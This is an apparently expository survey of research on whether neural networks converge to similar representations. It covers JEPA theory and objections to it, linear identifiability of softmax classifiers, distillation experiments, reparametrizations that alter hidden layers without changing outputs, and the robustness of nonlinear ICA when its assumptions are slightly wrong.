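| First item | Beach | Harbour | Kitchen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beach | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Harbour | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Kitchen | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

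A network with one coordinate could separate the kitchen from the two seaside scenes by placing the beach and the harbour at 0.71 and the kitchen at −1.41. It could instead separate the beach from the harbour by placing them at 1.22 and −1.22, with the kitchen at 0. Both choices satisfy the whitening constraint. The table's eigenvalues for these patterns are 0.7 and 0.3, and the loss for each is twice the difference between 1 and its eigenvalue. The loss is 0.6 for separating the kitchen and 1.4 for separating the beach from the harbour, so an ideal network separates the kitchen, whether its inputs are pictures or captions.

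In general, Balestriero and LeCun prove that the ideal network uses the patterns with the k largest eigenvalues, leaving out the constant pattern. The solution is unique up to rotation if the k-th eigenvalue is larger than the next one (the difference is called the spectral gap). If the pairs joined all three scenes to each other equally often, these two eigenvalues would be equal. One network could then separate the kitchen from the other two scenes, while another separated the beach.

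The gap also limits how much the representations differ when two modalities have somewhat different positive pairs. The root-mean-square distance between their vectors, after the best rotation, is at most 2√(2k) times the difference between their tables, divided by the gap. The difference is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix obtained by subtracting one table from the other. In the world of three scenes, the gap is 0.4, and the bound is useful only if the difference is below 0.2, since two unrelated encoders would be √2 apart. The bound is also loose. In 300 randomly generated worlds, the actual distance never exceeded 18 percent of it.

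### Good and bad views

Balestriero and LeCun use "nuisance" to mean details that belong to only one modality, such as a writer's style. A JEPA has good views if each positive pair consists of two separate observations, such as captions by two people, so that the nuisance differs within the pair. It has bad views if each pair consists of two altered copies of one observation, such as the same caption with different words hidden.

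Badly chosen views can lead a network to encode nuisance features, such as the style of a caption. If two altered copies of a caption preserve its style with a correlation of 0.9 but the scene's fourth most reliable feature with a correlation of only 0.7, a network with four coordinates will use at least one coordinate for style. Each coordinate used for style adds at least 2 to the squared distance from any network for another modality. The maximum squared distance is 2k, where k is the number of coordinates.

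Balestriero and LeCun describe next-token prediction as a JEPA with bad views, because it pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation, and both have the same author and style. The next-token loss divides into a prediction term and a term that prevents collapse. But the theorem about nuisance doesn't strictly apply to next-token prediction, and the solutions are unique at best up to an invertible linear map, which can stretch the arrangement of the representations. Balestriero and LeCun therefore treat poor alignment as a prediction to test.

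### Testing the views

The first test used Flickr30k, a collection of photographs with five captions each. Three text encoders of the same size were trained on the same captions, and the mutual nearest-neighbour score measured how closely each one matched DINOv2 on 1,000 new photographs. The encoder trained on different captions of the same photograph scored 0.232, the one trained on altered copies of a single caption scored 0.132, and the one trained on next-token prediction scored 0.122. Training the next-token encoder on two captions of the same photograph at a time raised its score only to 0.132, so knowing which captions belong together does not fully explain the advantage of good views.

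A larger test used the original web text for each image and two captions written by a model that could see the image. An encoder with 109 million parameters scored 0.109 on the Wikipedia pictures and captions after 21.6 million training samples with good views. An encoder of the same size trained with next-token prediction scored 0.111 after 900 million samples, about 42 times as many.

That ratio is only a rough estimate. Balestriero and LeCun did not score next-token prediction earlier in that run, so it may have reached 0.109 with fewer samples. Each good-view sample also contained three texts, so the ratio falls to 14 when measured in words or parts of words. With a smaller encoder and 21.6 million samples for both methods, the scores were 0.108 and 0.071.

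After 900 million samples, the good-view encoder's lead over much larger language models also held with CLIP's image encoder.

| Text model | Parameters | Score with DINOv2 | Score with CLIP's image encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JEPA with good views | 109 million | 0.184 | 0.230 |
| Next-token prediction on the same texts | 109 million | 0.111 | 0.146 |
| JEPA with bad views on the same texts | 109 million | 0.088 | 0.116 |
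| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 | 0.206 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 | 0.210 |

The comparison with the large language models depends partly on the captions, because the model that wrote them had learned from images. When Balestriero and LeCun replaced these captions with paraphrases of the web text written by a model that saw no images, the score of a smaller good-view encoder fell from 0.107 to 0.060. Bad views of the web text alone scored 0.055.

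The benefit of good views also seems to be greatest when the texts about an image differ a lot, as a caption and a product name do. With only the two written captions for each of 50 million images, good and bad views scored almost the same, 0.096 and 0.092. Adding the web text raised the good-view score to 0.125 and lowered the bad-view score to 0.063.

In a test on video that varied the training views for both image and text encoders, the two agreed most when both had good views (0.067) and least when neither did (0.039). But DINOv2, which learned from crops of single photographs, agreed more with an image encoder trained on crops (0.144) than with one trained on different frames (0.132). Two networks can therefore agree because their training pairs preserve the same nuisance information. Such agreement fits the theory but has little to do with the scene.

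### When both views show the same state

Li (November 2026) objected in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* that the most natural kind of good view removes the spectral gap. If both items in every positive pair show the same state, the table for the three scenes has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so all its eigenvalues are 1.

Every whitened function of the state now has a loss of zero. One network could separate the kitchen from the seaside while another separated the beach from the harbour, both with zero loss. Their vectors would be uncorrelated, so rotating one would bring it no closer to the other. With 60 states and 8 coordinates, the set of zero-loss solutions has 436 dimensions, while the set of rotations of any one solution has only 28. The solution is unique up to rotation only if the network has enough coordinates to represent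 every function of the state, which takes one fewer coordinate than there are states.

This objection does not apply to the formal theorem, which allows pairs that join different states, as in the original table. Li accepts that the theorem is correct as a conditional statement. But Balestriero and LeCun motivate it with two observations of one scene, and their main experiments pair texts about the same image. For pairs like these, the theorem's assumptions rule out the uniqueness it requires.

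Captions may not identify their scenes exactly. If some captions fit both the beach and the harbour, the text encoder can separate the kitchen more reliably than it can separate those two scenes, and its solution becomes unique again. Li proves a general version of this result for observations that leave out information. But if the photographs do identify their scenes, this breaks the assumption that every modality poses the same problem. The image encoder can still use any pattern, so the two encoders need not agree.

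When the loss doesn't fully determine what a network learns, other factors must. A real encoder can't assign vectors to photographs arbitrarily, and its design and training make some functions easier to learn than others. Image and text encoders may then agree because the functions they learn most easily happen to depend on the same features of a scene. If so, the model class, which the theorem leaves out, would be part of the explanation.

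The result about nuisance still holds because it doesn't need a spectral gap. It can show that two encoders must be misaligned, but not that they are aligned, because its lower bound on misalignment is zero for any two encoders that ignore nuisance, even if they are uncorrelated. The experiments are also still evidence that the choice of pairs affects alignment, although Li considers the comparison behind the figure of 42 times too limited to support a precise number.

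### A penalty that rewards nuisance

The experiments also differ from the theorem in how they prevent collapse. They use a penalty that pushes the distribution of the vectors towards a Gaussian, rather than whitening the vectors exactly. Balestriero and LeCun assume, but do not prove, that the solution is still unique up to rotation. *Good Views Are Not Enough* (Xu, 2026) constructs worlds where this assumption is false.

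In one of them, there are two scenes, each with two possible observations. A network that ignores nuisance can produce only two values, which fit a Gaussian badly. Using four values (1.3 and 0.1 for one scene, −1.3 and −0.1 for the other) makes the vectors within a pair less similar, but the better fit outweighs this. The total loss falls below 0.369, while every network that ignores nuisance has a loss above 0.417. All the best solutions therefore encode nuisance despite the good views. Swapping the two values within one scene gives an equally good solution, and no rotation maps one solution to the other.

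Xu also proves that nuisance remains in a world with 513 scenes and 512 coordinates, even when the vectors are also exactly whitened. The guaranteed amount is only 0.015 percent of the variance, and the construction assigns half of all observations to two of the scenes. These examples show that the penalty doesn't guarantee uniqueness in general, but not how much nuisance the encoders in the experiments retained.

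Ignoring nuisance detail can also make a representation less useful. In another test by Xu, the next token depended on both the scene and a detail that varied between descriptions of it. A JEPA with whitening matched the scene more closely than next-token prediction did, but a simple classifier predicted the token much worse from the JEPA's representation (a loss of 0.674) than from the one learned by next-token prediction (0.387). When the token depended only on the scene, the JEPA did slightly better.

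## Classifiers that predict alike and represent differently

Most classifiers and language models have a vector for each possible answer. They multiply each one by a vector for the input and turn the results into probabilities. If two such networks give exactly the same probabilities, then under a mild condition their last hidden layers provably match up to an invertible linear map. But separately trained networks never agree exactly, and when their probabilities are only close, their last hidden layers can be completely uncorrelated.

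### What equal predictions determine

Let f(x) be a network's last hidden representation of the input x, also known as its embedding, with M coordinates. Each label y has its own vector g(y), also with M coordinates. The probability of y is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all labels y′. In a language model, x is the text so far and the labels are the possible next tokens. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, show that GPT-2, BERT and many image networks have this form.

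They also prove that these models are linearly identifiable, meaning that two models with the same output probabilities can differ in their embeddings only by an invertible linear map. The proof is short. Dividing the probability of "dog" by the probability of "cat" cancels the sum, so

log [p(dog | x) / p(cat | x)] = f(x)·(g(dog) − g(cat)).

If a second network gives the same probabilities, its own embedding and label vectors must produce the same number. Each further label adds another such equation. M + 1 labels give M equations, which are enough to calculate one network's embedding from the other's, using the same matrix for every input.

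This requires the differences between label vectors to point in M independent directions and the embeddings to vary in all M directions. These two requirements make up the diversity condition.

For example, suppose a network with M = 2 has label vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). An input at (1, 2) then has log ratios of 1 and 2 relative to the first label. If another network has label vectors (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1), it can produce those ratios only by placing the input at (0.5, 1.5). In general, an input at (a, b) in the first network must be at (a/2, b − a/2) in the second. With only two labels, there would be a single equation, and the input could lie anywhere along a line.

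GPT-2 easily meets the requirement on the number of labels, since it has about 50,000 tokens and only a thousand or so coordinates. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 64 units in its last hidden layer does not, because ten labels can fix at most nine directions. This fits Kornblith and colleagues' finding that two such networks shared only about ten dimensions in this layer.

Even when the theorem applies, the linear map between two networks can lower their CKA or give inputs different nearest neighbours. The theorem does not cover earlier layers. It compares two learned representations, and *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) distinguishes such a comparison from recovering the true factors behind the data.

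Roeder and colleagues tested the theorem in a case with no misspecification, where two networks learned labels produced by a third network of the same design. The canonical correlation between the two networks' embeddings rose to its maximum during training. In contrastive networks trained on CIFAR-10, similarity increased with the amount of data and with width, from 64 to 8,192 units. Across four sizes of GPT-2, the last hidden layers were much more alike than three earlier layers were. The theorem doesn't cover this last comparison, since the four models differ in width and don't make identical predictions.

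### Close predictions, unrelated embeddings

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a small Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models doesn't guarantee similar embeddings. Their construction rearranges the label vectors, moves the embeddings along with them, and then lengthens the label vectors. Maximum likelihood training reduces the divergence between the data and the model, so two imperfect fits may represent their inputs differently even when both are good.

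We can draw a version of it with four labels on a circle. Two networks place pictures as follows:

| Class | Network 1 | Network 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Car | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Truck | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

In each network, a label's vector points in the same direction as its class but has length ρ. No linear map turns one arrangement into the other, because linear maps keep opposite points opposite, and cats and cars are opposite each other in network 1 but at right angles in network 2. If the classes are equally common, the two canonical correlations are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5.

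Now consider a picture of a cat. The dot products that determine the probabilities are known as logits. Both networks give "cat" a logit of ρ and "truck" a logit of 0. Network 1 gives "dog" 0 and "car" −ρ, while network 2 does the reverse. They disagree only about which wrong answer is less likely. The divergence weights this disagreement by the probability of those answers, and it comes to

ρ(1 − e^(−ρ)) / (e^ρ + 2 + e^(−ρ)).

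The same holds for the other three classes. Lengthening the label vectors makes both networks more confident, so the wrong answers count for less:

| Length of label vectors | Probability of the correct label | Divergence between networks | Mean canonical correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.015 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.9998 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.99999 | 0.00007 | 0.5 |

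If every picture has one certain label, this model class is misspecified, because its probabilities never reach exactly 1. Lengthening the label vectors brings both networks' predictions as close to the truth as we like, and so makes their outputs more alike, without changing their embeddings. The capacity hypothesis therefore needs a further reason why hidden layers should converge as errors shrink.

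With five labels, both canonical correlations can be exactly zero. This happens if network 1 places the classes in order around the corners of a regular pentagon and network 2 places them in order at every second corner. When Nielsen and colleagues simulated such a pair and increased the length of the label vectors from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001. This arrangement would not work for three labels with one point per class, because canonical correlation does not distinguish between triangles, but the paper gives a separate construction for that case.

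The mutual nearest-neighbour score would not detect any of this. Suppose each class is a tight cluster of many pictures that rotates as a whole to its new place. Each picture then keeps its nearest neighbours, so the score is 1 even with the pentagon. This is an extreme form of the pattern that Gröger and colleagues found between vision and language models.

### Retrained image classifiers

Nielsen and colleagues looked for the effect in practice by training ResNets on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional embeddings. Each class formed a cluster. Trucks and automobiles were neighbours in every run, but other clusters changed places. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one network, and between automobiles and horses in another. These two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

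The pair shows that equal loss doesn't imply equal representations. But the two networks' predictions also differed substantially, with a divergence of about 1.1 in each direction, almost as large as the loss itself. Two coordinates are very few for ten classes. On a circle, each cluster has only two neighbours, so a network can't put trucks next to every class they resemble, and different training runs may preserve different resemblances. This constraint is weaker in networks with hundreds of coordinates.

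In a second experiment, Nielsen and colleagues trained networks to classify points in a plane by their angle, with 4, 6, 10 or 18 labels. They trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units, and kept those with over 90 percent accuracy. Wider networks had more similar predictions and embeddings, and these similarities varied less from pair to pair. With six labels, the accuracy filter removed four of the narrowest networks and none of the widest, so it probably made the narrow ones look more consistent than they were. The theorem doesn't explain this trend, which must come from how wider networks train or from their smaller approximation errors.

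### Distances that count unlikely answers

Kullback–Leibler divergence fails here because it gives almost no weight to unlikely labels. Nielsen and colleagues therefore propose a distance that weights every label equally. For each label, it compares how the log-probability varies across inputs in the two models, after dividing by each model's typical spread. It does the same across labels for each input, then takes the largest discrepancy. If this distance is at most ε, then a measure of dissimilarity between the models' embeddings, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε.

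In the simulated pair, the distance stayed near 1.32 while the divergence vanished, so the distance detects the rearrangement. But the guarantee is hard to use. With two coordinates, it is informative only if ε is below 0.25, but the distance between the two CIFAR-10 networks was 1.55. With 768 coordinates, ε would have to be below 0.0007.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler distance. They subtract the average logit for each input and take the root-mean-square distance d between the two models' lists of logits. They prove that

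mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (Mμ),

where μ is the variance of one model's logits along the weakest of the M directions in which they vary. In the example with four labels, d is √2 times ρ, so it grows from 4.2 to 17.0 as the divergence falls. Since μ also grows, to ρ², the bound is always 0, whatever the length of the label vectors. (The true value is 0.5.) To guarantee a correlation of 0.9, d² would have to be a tenth as large.

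If every label has a probability of at least τ, a small divergence does limit the logit distance, but only very weakly. The limit allows d² to be as large as 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence, which is a factor of about 3.4 million for τ = 0.0001. In a language model with 50,000 tokens, τ can't be above 0.00002, so the factor is even larger.

We can therefore infer little about the last hidden layer from a classifier's accuracy, loss and most likely answers, but the full list of log-probabilities, including those of implausible answers, can support a guarantee about that layer.

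### Copying a teacher's predictions

This matters for distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. The usual training objective includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher. Nielsen and colleagues compared students trained on that divergence with students trained on the squared logit distance. One of their datasets, SUB, contains generated pictures of birds from 33 classes, each with one of 33 attributes, such as crest colour. They tested whether a linear classifier could predict the attribute from the student's embedding.

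| Data and training objective | Label accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher | Attribute accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic, divergence | 99.9% | 0.58 | – |
| Synthetic, logits | 99.9% | 0.999 | – |
| CIFAR-100, divergence | 48.0% | 0.52 | – |
| CIFAR-100, logits | 49.3% | 0.76 | – |
| SUB, divergence | 93% | 0.42 | 6% |
| SUB, logits | 92% | 0.99 | 72% |

On SUB, the teacher's attribute accuracy was 92 percent, compared with 3 percent for guessing. The student trained on the divergence was the best at naming birds, but a linear classifier could recover almost nothing about the birds' attributes from its embedding. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in what researchers can recover from their embeddings.

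The comparison is flawed because, on SUB and the synthetic data, students trained on logits also ended up with a smaller divergence from the teacher than students trained to minimize that divergence. So optimization error explains part of the gap, and the experiment doesn't show how the two kinds of student would compare at equal divergence. On CIFAR-100, where teacher and student were ResNets of different sizes, even students trained on logits still differed substantially from the teacher. Matching the logits of unlikely labels can also make a student copy the teacher's noise. Nielsen and colleagues did not test language models. They suggest that something else, perhaps the early phase of training, explains why ordinary training often produces linearly similar embeddings.

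### An elephant in the hidden layer

When a hidden layer has more units than the labels can constrain, networks with identical predictions can have very different hidden representations. *Not all solutions are created equal* describes all the best fits of a linear network with one hidden layer. In one task, the network receives a random code for each item and must output the item's place in a hierarchy. One of the best fits produces perfect outputs even though its hidden representations of the items form the shape of an elephant.

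The researchers then moved networks at random among the best-fitting solutions and compared them. The RSA correlation between unconstrained networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not they computed the same function. Linear regression from one network's hidden layer to another's was also misleading, because it fit well when the source network carried a lot of information irrelevant to its task, even if the other network had learned a different function.

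Requiring robustness to noise in the weights makes the arrangement unique up to rotation, but requiring accuracy on new data or robustness to noise in the inputs does not. Given suitable noise levels, random changes to the weights raise the expected loss by an amount proportional to ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖², where H contains the hidden activations and W₂ the output weights. For the linear network discussed earlier, with hidden layer (ax₁, bx₂), this sum is smallest at the same solution that the gradient term in stochastic gradient descent selects. Minimizing the size of all the weights also gives a unique arrangement, but it can be a different one because it depends on how the inputs are scaled.

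Nonlinear networks can also change their hidden representations without changing their predictions. In a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units trained on MNIST, the researchers changed the activations for 1,024 images until together they resembled a picture of two elephants. The network's predicted digit stayed the same for every training image. In a separate test, they reparametrized trained networks without changing their outputs, and most of these versions lost accuracy faster than the originals when the weights were noisy. A network's tolerance of such noise is therefore better evidence about its hidden layer than its accuracy is.

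### Raising a similarity score without changing the function

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extend this analysis to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They prove that a broad class of function-preserving weight changes can only add, duplicate or rescale features in the hidden layer. For example, a new unit with an output weight of zero adds a feature to the hidden layer but doesn't change the network's output. In a ReLU network, multiplying that unit's input weights by 100 makes its feature dominate the distances between the inputs' hidden representations.

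Small ReLU networks can solve XOR, the task of detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on, with different internal representations. Training produced six solutions in two families, whose similarity tables were nearly uncorrelated. Adding an unused feature from one family to a network from the other, then duplicating and enlarging that feature, brought the network's table close to the first family's without changing the network's function.

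The range of RSA scores that a network can reach in this way grows with its width, up to a limit. For ReLU networks, the limit depends on the test inputs and the representation used for comparison, but not on the function the network computes. If the number of test inputs is at most one more than the number of input coordinates, as is common with images, scores arbitrarily close to 1 and −1 are usually possible. Guaranteeing this full range can take up to 44 extra units for 10 test images and up to 499,499 for 1,000, although fewer may be enough.

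Ordinary training does not favour large unused units, and weight decay shrinks them. The extreme scores are possible, but there is no evidence that they are common. Theiss and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights that compute the function removes unused features and gives all sufficiently wide networks the same similarity table. Each remaining feature then counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. A similarity score is better evidence about what a network computes if there is reason to think its weights are close to this minimum.

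The result also weakens the multitask argument that networks converge because harder tasks leave fewer adequate representations. If networks get wider as their tasks get harder, the number of adequate representations need not shrink.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The elephants and the unused units were constructed deliberately, but in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compare two networks that arose from ordinary searches. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so a single picture, in this case of a skull, shows the network's complete behaviour. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked among 15 variants. Kumar and colleagues trained the other by gradient descent to reproduce the picture, using the same architecture but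 starting from new random weights.

The two networks' output pictures look identical, but the pictures formed by plotting each hidden unit's activation at every pixel differ greatly. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, the hidden units' pictures are irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network might make the mouth taller or close one eye, while such changes in the copy distort the skull and break its symmetry.

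Kumar and colleagues call the copy's representation fractured, because it encodes one regularity in separate pieces, and entangled, because changing one feature disturbs others. A rotation of the hidden layer doesn't seem to explain the difference, since changing the weights in random directions gave similar results. Approximation error can't explain it either, because the architecture can produce the skull exactly, as the Picbreeder network shows. The difference therefore comes from how each search reached its solution. In the Picbreeder search, the skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like skulls.

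An observer could not tell the two networks apart from their pixel colours, but would see the difference at once after changing a few weights. This is a stronger demonstration than the CIFAR-10 pair, whose predictions differed, but it covers only a few pictures, relies on visual judgement instead of a similarity measure, and compares searches that differ in several ways at once. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether networks trained on many skulls would learn symmetry as a single feature.

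Their evidence that large language models have fractured representations is weaker. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in three out of three trials but failed each time with chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests separate procedures for the same sum. GPT-4 does not make this mistake, but its correct answers could come from one general procedure or from several that all work.

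## Latent-factor models whose assumptions are slightly wrong

A latent-factor model explains each observation as a mixture of hidden quantities, called sources or latent factors. If that explanation is right, we can compare learners' representations with the true sources as well as with each other. We can compare two classifiers' hidden layers only with each other, because the training data don't determine a correct hidden layer.

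Suppose two people talk at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices, so the recordings are x = As, where s lists the voices and A is a matrix of weights. Linear independent component analysis (ICA) recovers s from x alone by assuming that the sources, here the voices, are statistically independent. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) notes that this assumption determines the sources up to their order and scale.

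ICA first whitens the recordings, which leaves only an unknown rotation between them and the sources. It then looks for weighted sums with an extreme value of some statistic, such as the average fourth power. For two uniformly distributed sources with variance 1, the sum s₁cos θ + s₂sin θ has an average fourth power of 1.8 + 0.6 sin²(2θ). This is lowest when the sum contains only one source and highest when it mixes both equally. For two Gaussian sources the value is 3 at every angle, so it can't reveal the rotation. No other statistic can either, because rotating independent Gaussian variables of equal variance doesn't change their joint distribution.

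### Why nonlinear mixing hides the sources

Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence is no longer enough to identify the sources if the mixing can be any smooth invertible function. Suppose two independent sources are uniform on a square. We can draw a circle inside the square and rotate each ring of points within it by an angle that depends on the ring's radius. This swirl leaves the points uniformly distributed, so the new coordinates are also independent, but inside the circle each one mixes both sources. We can't tell from the data whether the original or the swirled coordinates are the true sources.

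The Darmois construction produces independent coordinates from almost any data. Given two recordings of the same two voices, it replaces each value in the first recording with its percentile, and each value in the second with its percentile among moments when the first recording had the same value. The results are independent even though the first one still mixes both voices.

Researchers therefore restrict the mixing function. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, ask which classes of functions make recovery possible. Other work proves recovery for polynomials and for piecewise linear functions, under further conditions. Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, prove recovery for sparse mixing, where each source affects only some of the measurements. They concede that the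 sparsity assumption probably fails for microphones that all pick up the same animals.

### Theorems that fail under the slightest misspecification

Real data will satisfy these restrictions only approximately. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, show that some of the theorems stop being useful however small the violation.

The problem arises when a restricted class is dense, meaning that its members can approximate every continuous invertible function as closely as we like. Polynomials of unlimited degree and piecewise linear functions with unlimited pieces are both dense. A dense class excludes the swirl but contains functions arbitrarily close to it.

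Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues formalize the argument for polynomial mixing functions in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023). Let f be the true mixing and f̃ a spurious alternative that produces exactly the same data from different sources. For any ε > 0, there are polynomials g and g̃ that stay within ε of f and f̃, respectively, everywhere. The data they generate differ from the real data by less than ε in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one distribution must move to produce the other. Both polynomials therefore fit almost perfectly, and the theorem that assumes an exactly polynomial mixing gives no reason to prefer g.

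Even if the true mixing is a polynomial, so that the model class is correct, another polynomial can imitate a spurious alternative so well that only an enormous sample would distinguish it from the true mixing. If the true mixing isn't a polynomial and the model allows polynomials of any degree, no polynomial is the best approximation, because another always comes closer. Requiring the true mixing to be "nearly polynomial" wouldn't rule out any continuous function, because polynomials can approximate all of them closely.

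Limiting the polynomial degree helps in some cases. When the true mixing is a polynomial, imitating a spurious solution usually requires a higher degree, so a learner that prefers short descriptions would choose the true mixing. But if the true mixing lies outside the model class, this works only if it is easier to approximate than every spurious alternative, which Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues call hard to verify.

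### An autoencoder that leaves the true solution

Buchholz and Schölkopf use two Gaussian sources and a swirl to demonstrate the problem. The swirl moves only the points within a distance of 1 from the centre, about 39 percent of them. It turns points the most, by 105 degrees, at a distance of 0.71.

They used a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network estimates the sources from an observation and adds random noise, and a decoder network reconstructs the observation from the noisy estimate. Training also keeps the distribution of the estimates close to a standard Gaussian. They first trained the decoder to compute the swirl and the encoder to undo it, until the mean error was below 0.001. Because these networks use ReLU units, the decoder computed a piecewise linear approximation of the swirl. They then generated new data with this decoder and trained the autoencoder on that data,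 starting from the same decoder and encoder.

Training started from the true mixing, which the model class contained, but the autoencoder moved away from it and learned a simple rotation or reflection of the data. That solution treats the swirled points as if they were the sources, although a theorem guarantees recovery up to a linear map for Gaussian sources and piecewise linear mixing.

Buchholz and Schölkopf attribute this to the autoencoder's bias towards simple functions that preserve geometry. The encoder's noise is a likely cause of this bias. Near the edge of the exact swirl, neighbouring rings turn by very different angles, which stretches some small distances by a factor of about 14. A decoder that computes the swirl would amplify the noise by the same factor, while a rotation doesn't amplify it.

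The failure would be hard to detect from the correlation between true and estimated sources. With the best rotation, this correlation would still be about 0.94, because the swirl moves only points near the centre, which contribute little to the variance.

### Mixing that preserves small distances

A local isometry is a function that preserves all small distances, as rolling up a sheet of paper does. Its matrix of partial derivatives Df(s) satisfies Df(s)ᵀDf(s) = I at every point s. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) give an example with images in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*. When a white square moves sideways across a black background, each small step changes the same number of pixels, so the mapping from position to image is a local isometry apart from a constant scale. If the square's size also varies, the mapping is no longer exactly a local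 isometry, because moving a larger square changes more pixels.

Horan, Richardson and Weiss proved in 2021 that ICA with locally isometric mixing recovers non-Gaussian sources up to order and sign. If two local isometries explain the same data, applying one and then undoing the other maps the space of sources to itself and preserves small distances. This map can only be a rotation, a reflection or a shift, and linear ICA can resolve that remaining ambiguity.

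Buchholz and Schölkopf extend this to functions that are only nearly isometric. They measure the distance Θ from a local isometry by

Θ(f)ᵖ = ∫ [dist(Df(s), rotations)ᵖ + dist(Df(s)⁻¹, rotations)ᵖ] ds,

where p is a fixed power. A matrix that stretches space by factors σ₁, σ₂, … along perpendicular directions has distance √Σ(σᵢ − 1)² from the nearest rotation. For example, let p = 2 and suppose three sources fill a cube of volume 1. If the mixing stretches one direction by 10 percent everywhere, Θ is √(0.1² + 0.091²), or about 0.135. The swirl is much further from an isometry because it stretches some distances 14-fold.

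The proof relies on a theorem from the study of elastic materials. If a function's derivative is close to some rotation at every point, the whole function is close to a single rotation plus a shift. This isn't obvious, because the nearest rotation to the derivative could change gradually from point to point.

The learner must choose, from all models that reproduce the observed distribution, the one whose inverse is closest to a local isometry. Its estimate of the sources s then has the form As + b + h(s), where A is a rotation, b is a shift and the size of h is at most a constant times Θ(f). Other models that fit the data equally well can be completely wrong.

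### Nearly linear mixing

The remaining problem is linear ICA with a nonlinear disturbance, x = As + ηh(s), where η is small. We can assume h is uncorrelated with the sources s, because A can absorb any linear part. Buchholz and Schölkopf prove that standard ICA statistics still have a local maximum or minimum near each correct unmixing direction, at a distance from it proportional to η.

The mean correlation coefficient measures how well a model recovers the true sources. It pairs each source with one estimate and averages the absolute correlations, using the pairing that makes this average highest. For small η, the score is at least 1 − Cη² for some constant C. The possible loss grows with the square of η because a small uncorrelated error hardly affects a correlation. If an estimate equals the source plus an uncorrelated error one tenth as large, the correlation is 1/√1.01, or about 0.995.

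Together, the two steps show that the mean correlation is at least 1 − C′Θ(f)² for nearly isometric mixing, provided Θ is small enough. The constant C′ depends on the sources but not on f. Halving the distance from an isometry therefore cuts the bound on the lost correlation to a quarter.

In simulations of the linear step with five sources, a cubic disturbance and a million samples, the errors roughly followed the predicted rates for η between 0.01 and 0.1, but above 0.1 the unmixing directions were badly wrong. The simulations started from the correct unmixing directions, so they don't show that an algorithm would find those directions unaided.

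Buchholz and Schölkopf give some reason to expect mixing in high dimensions to be nearly isometric. They show that, for a certain kind of smooth random function from d sources to D measurements, the expected squared distance of the derivative from a rotation is at most (d² + d)/D. With 5 sources and 3,000 measurements, this bound is 0.01. Real measurements, such as neighbouring pixels, are not independent random functions of the sources, so real mixing may be further from an isometry.

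When there are more measurements than sources, the guarantee also assumes that the learner knows exactly which surface the data lie on. Nash proved in 1954 that finely wrinkled local isometries can approximate any such surface, much as paper can be crumpled into a ball without stretching. So if noise or a small sample blurs the surface, the problem with dense classes returns. Buchholz and Schölkopf suggest penalizing higher derivatives, which would rule out such wrinkles.

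### When parts of an observation depend on each other

Assumptions about statistical dependence can also be wrong. Earlier theorems assume that an observation can be divided into three blocks that are independent once we know the hidden variables. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give a chest X-ray as a counterexample in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*. The hidden variable is the state of a patient's lung cancer. But how deeply the patient breathes in affects many regions of the image, so those regions remain dependent even when we know the state of the cancer.

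The three-block method is easiest to follow when the hidden variable has finitely many values. For a fixed value of the second block, the data give a matrix whose eigenvalues are the probabilities of that value under each hidden state, so different eigenvalues correspond to different hidden states. Dependence between the blocks perturbs this matrix. If the perturbation has size at most P, each eigenvalue moves by at most κP, where κ ≥ 1 measures how hard it is to infer the hidden state from the first block.

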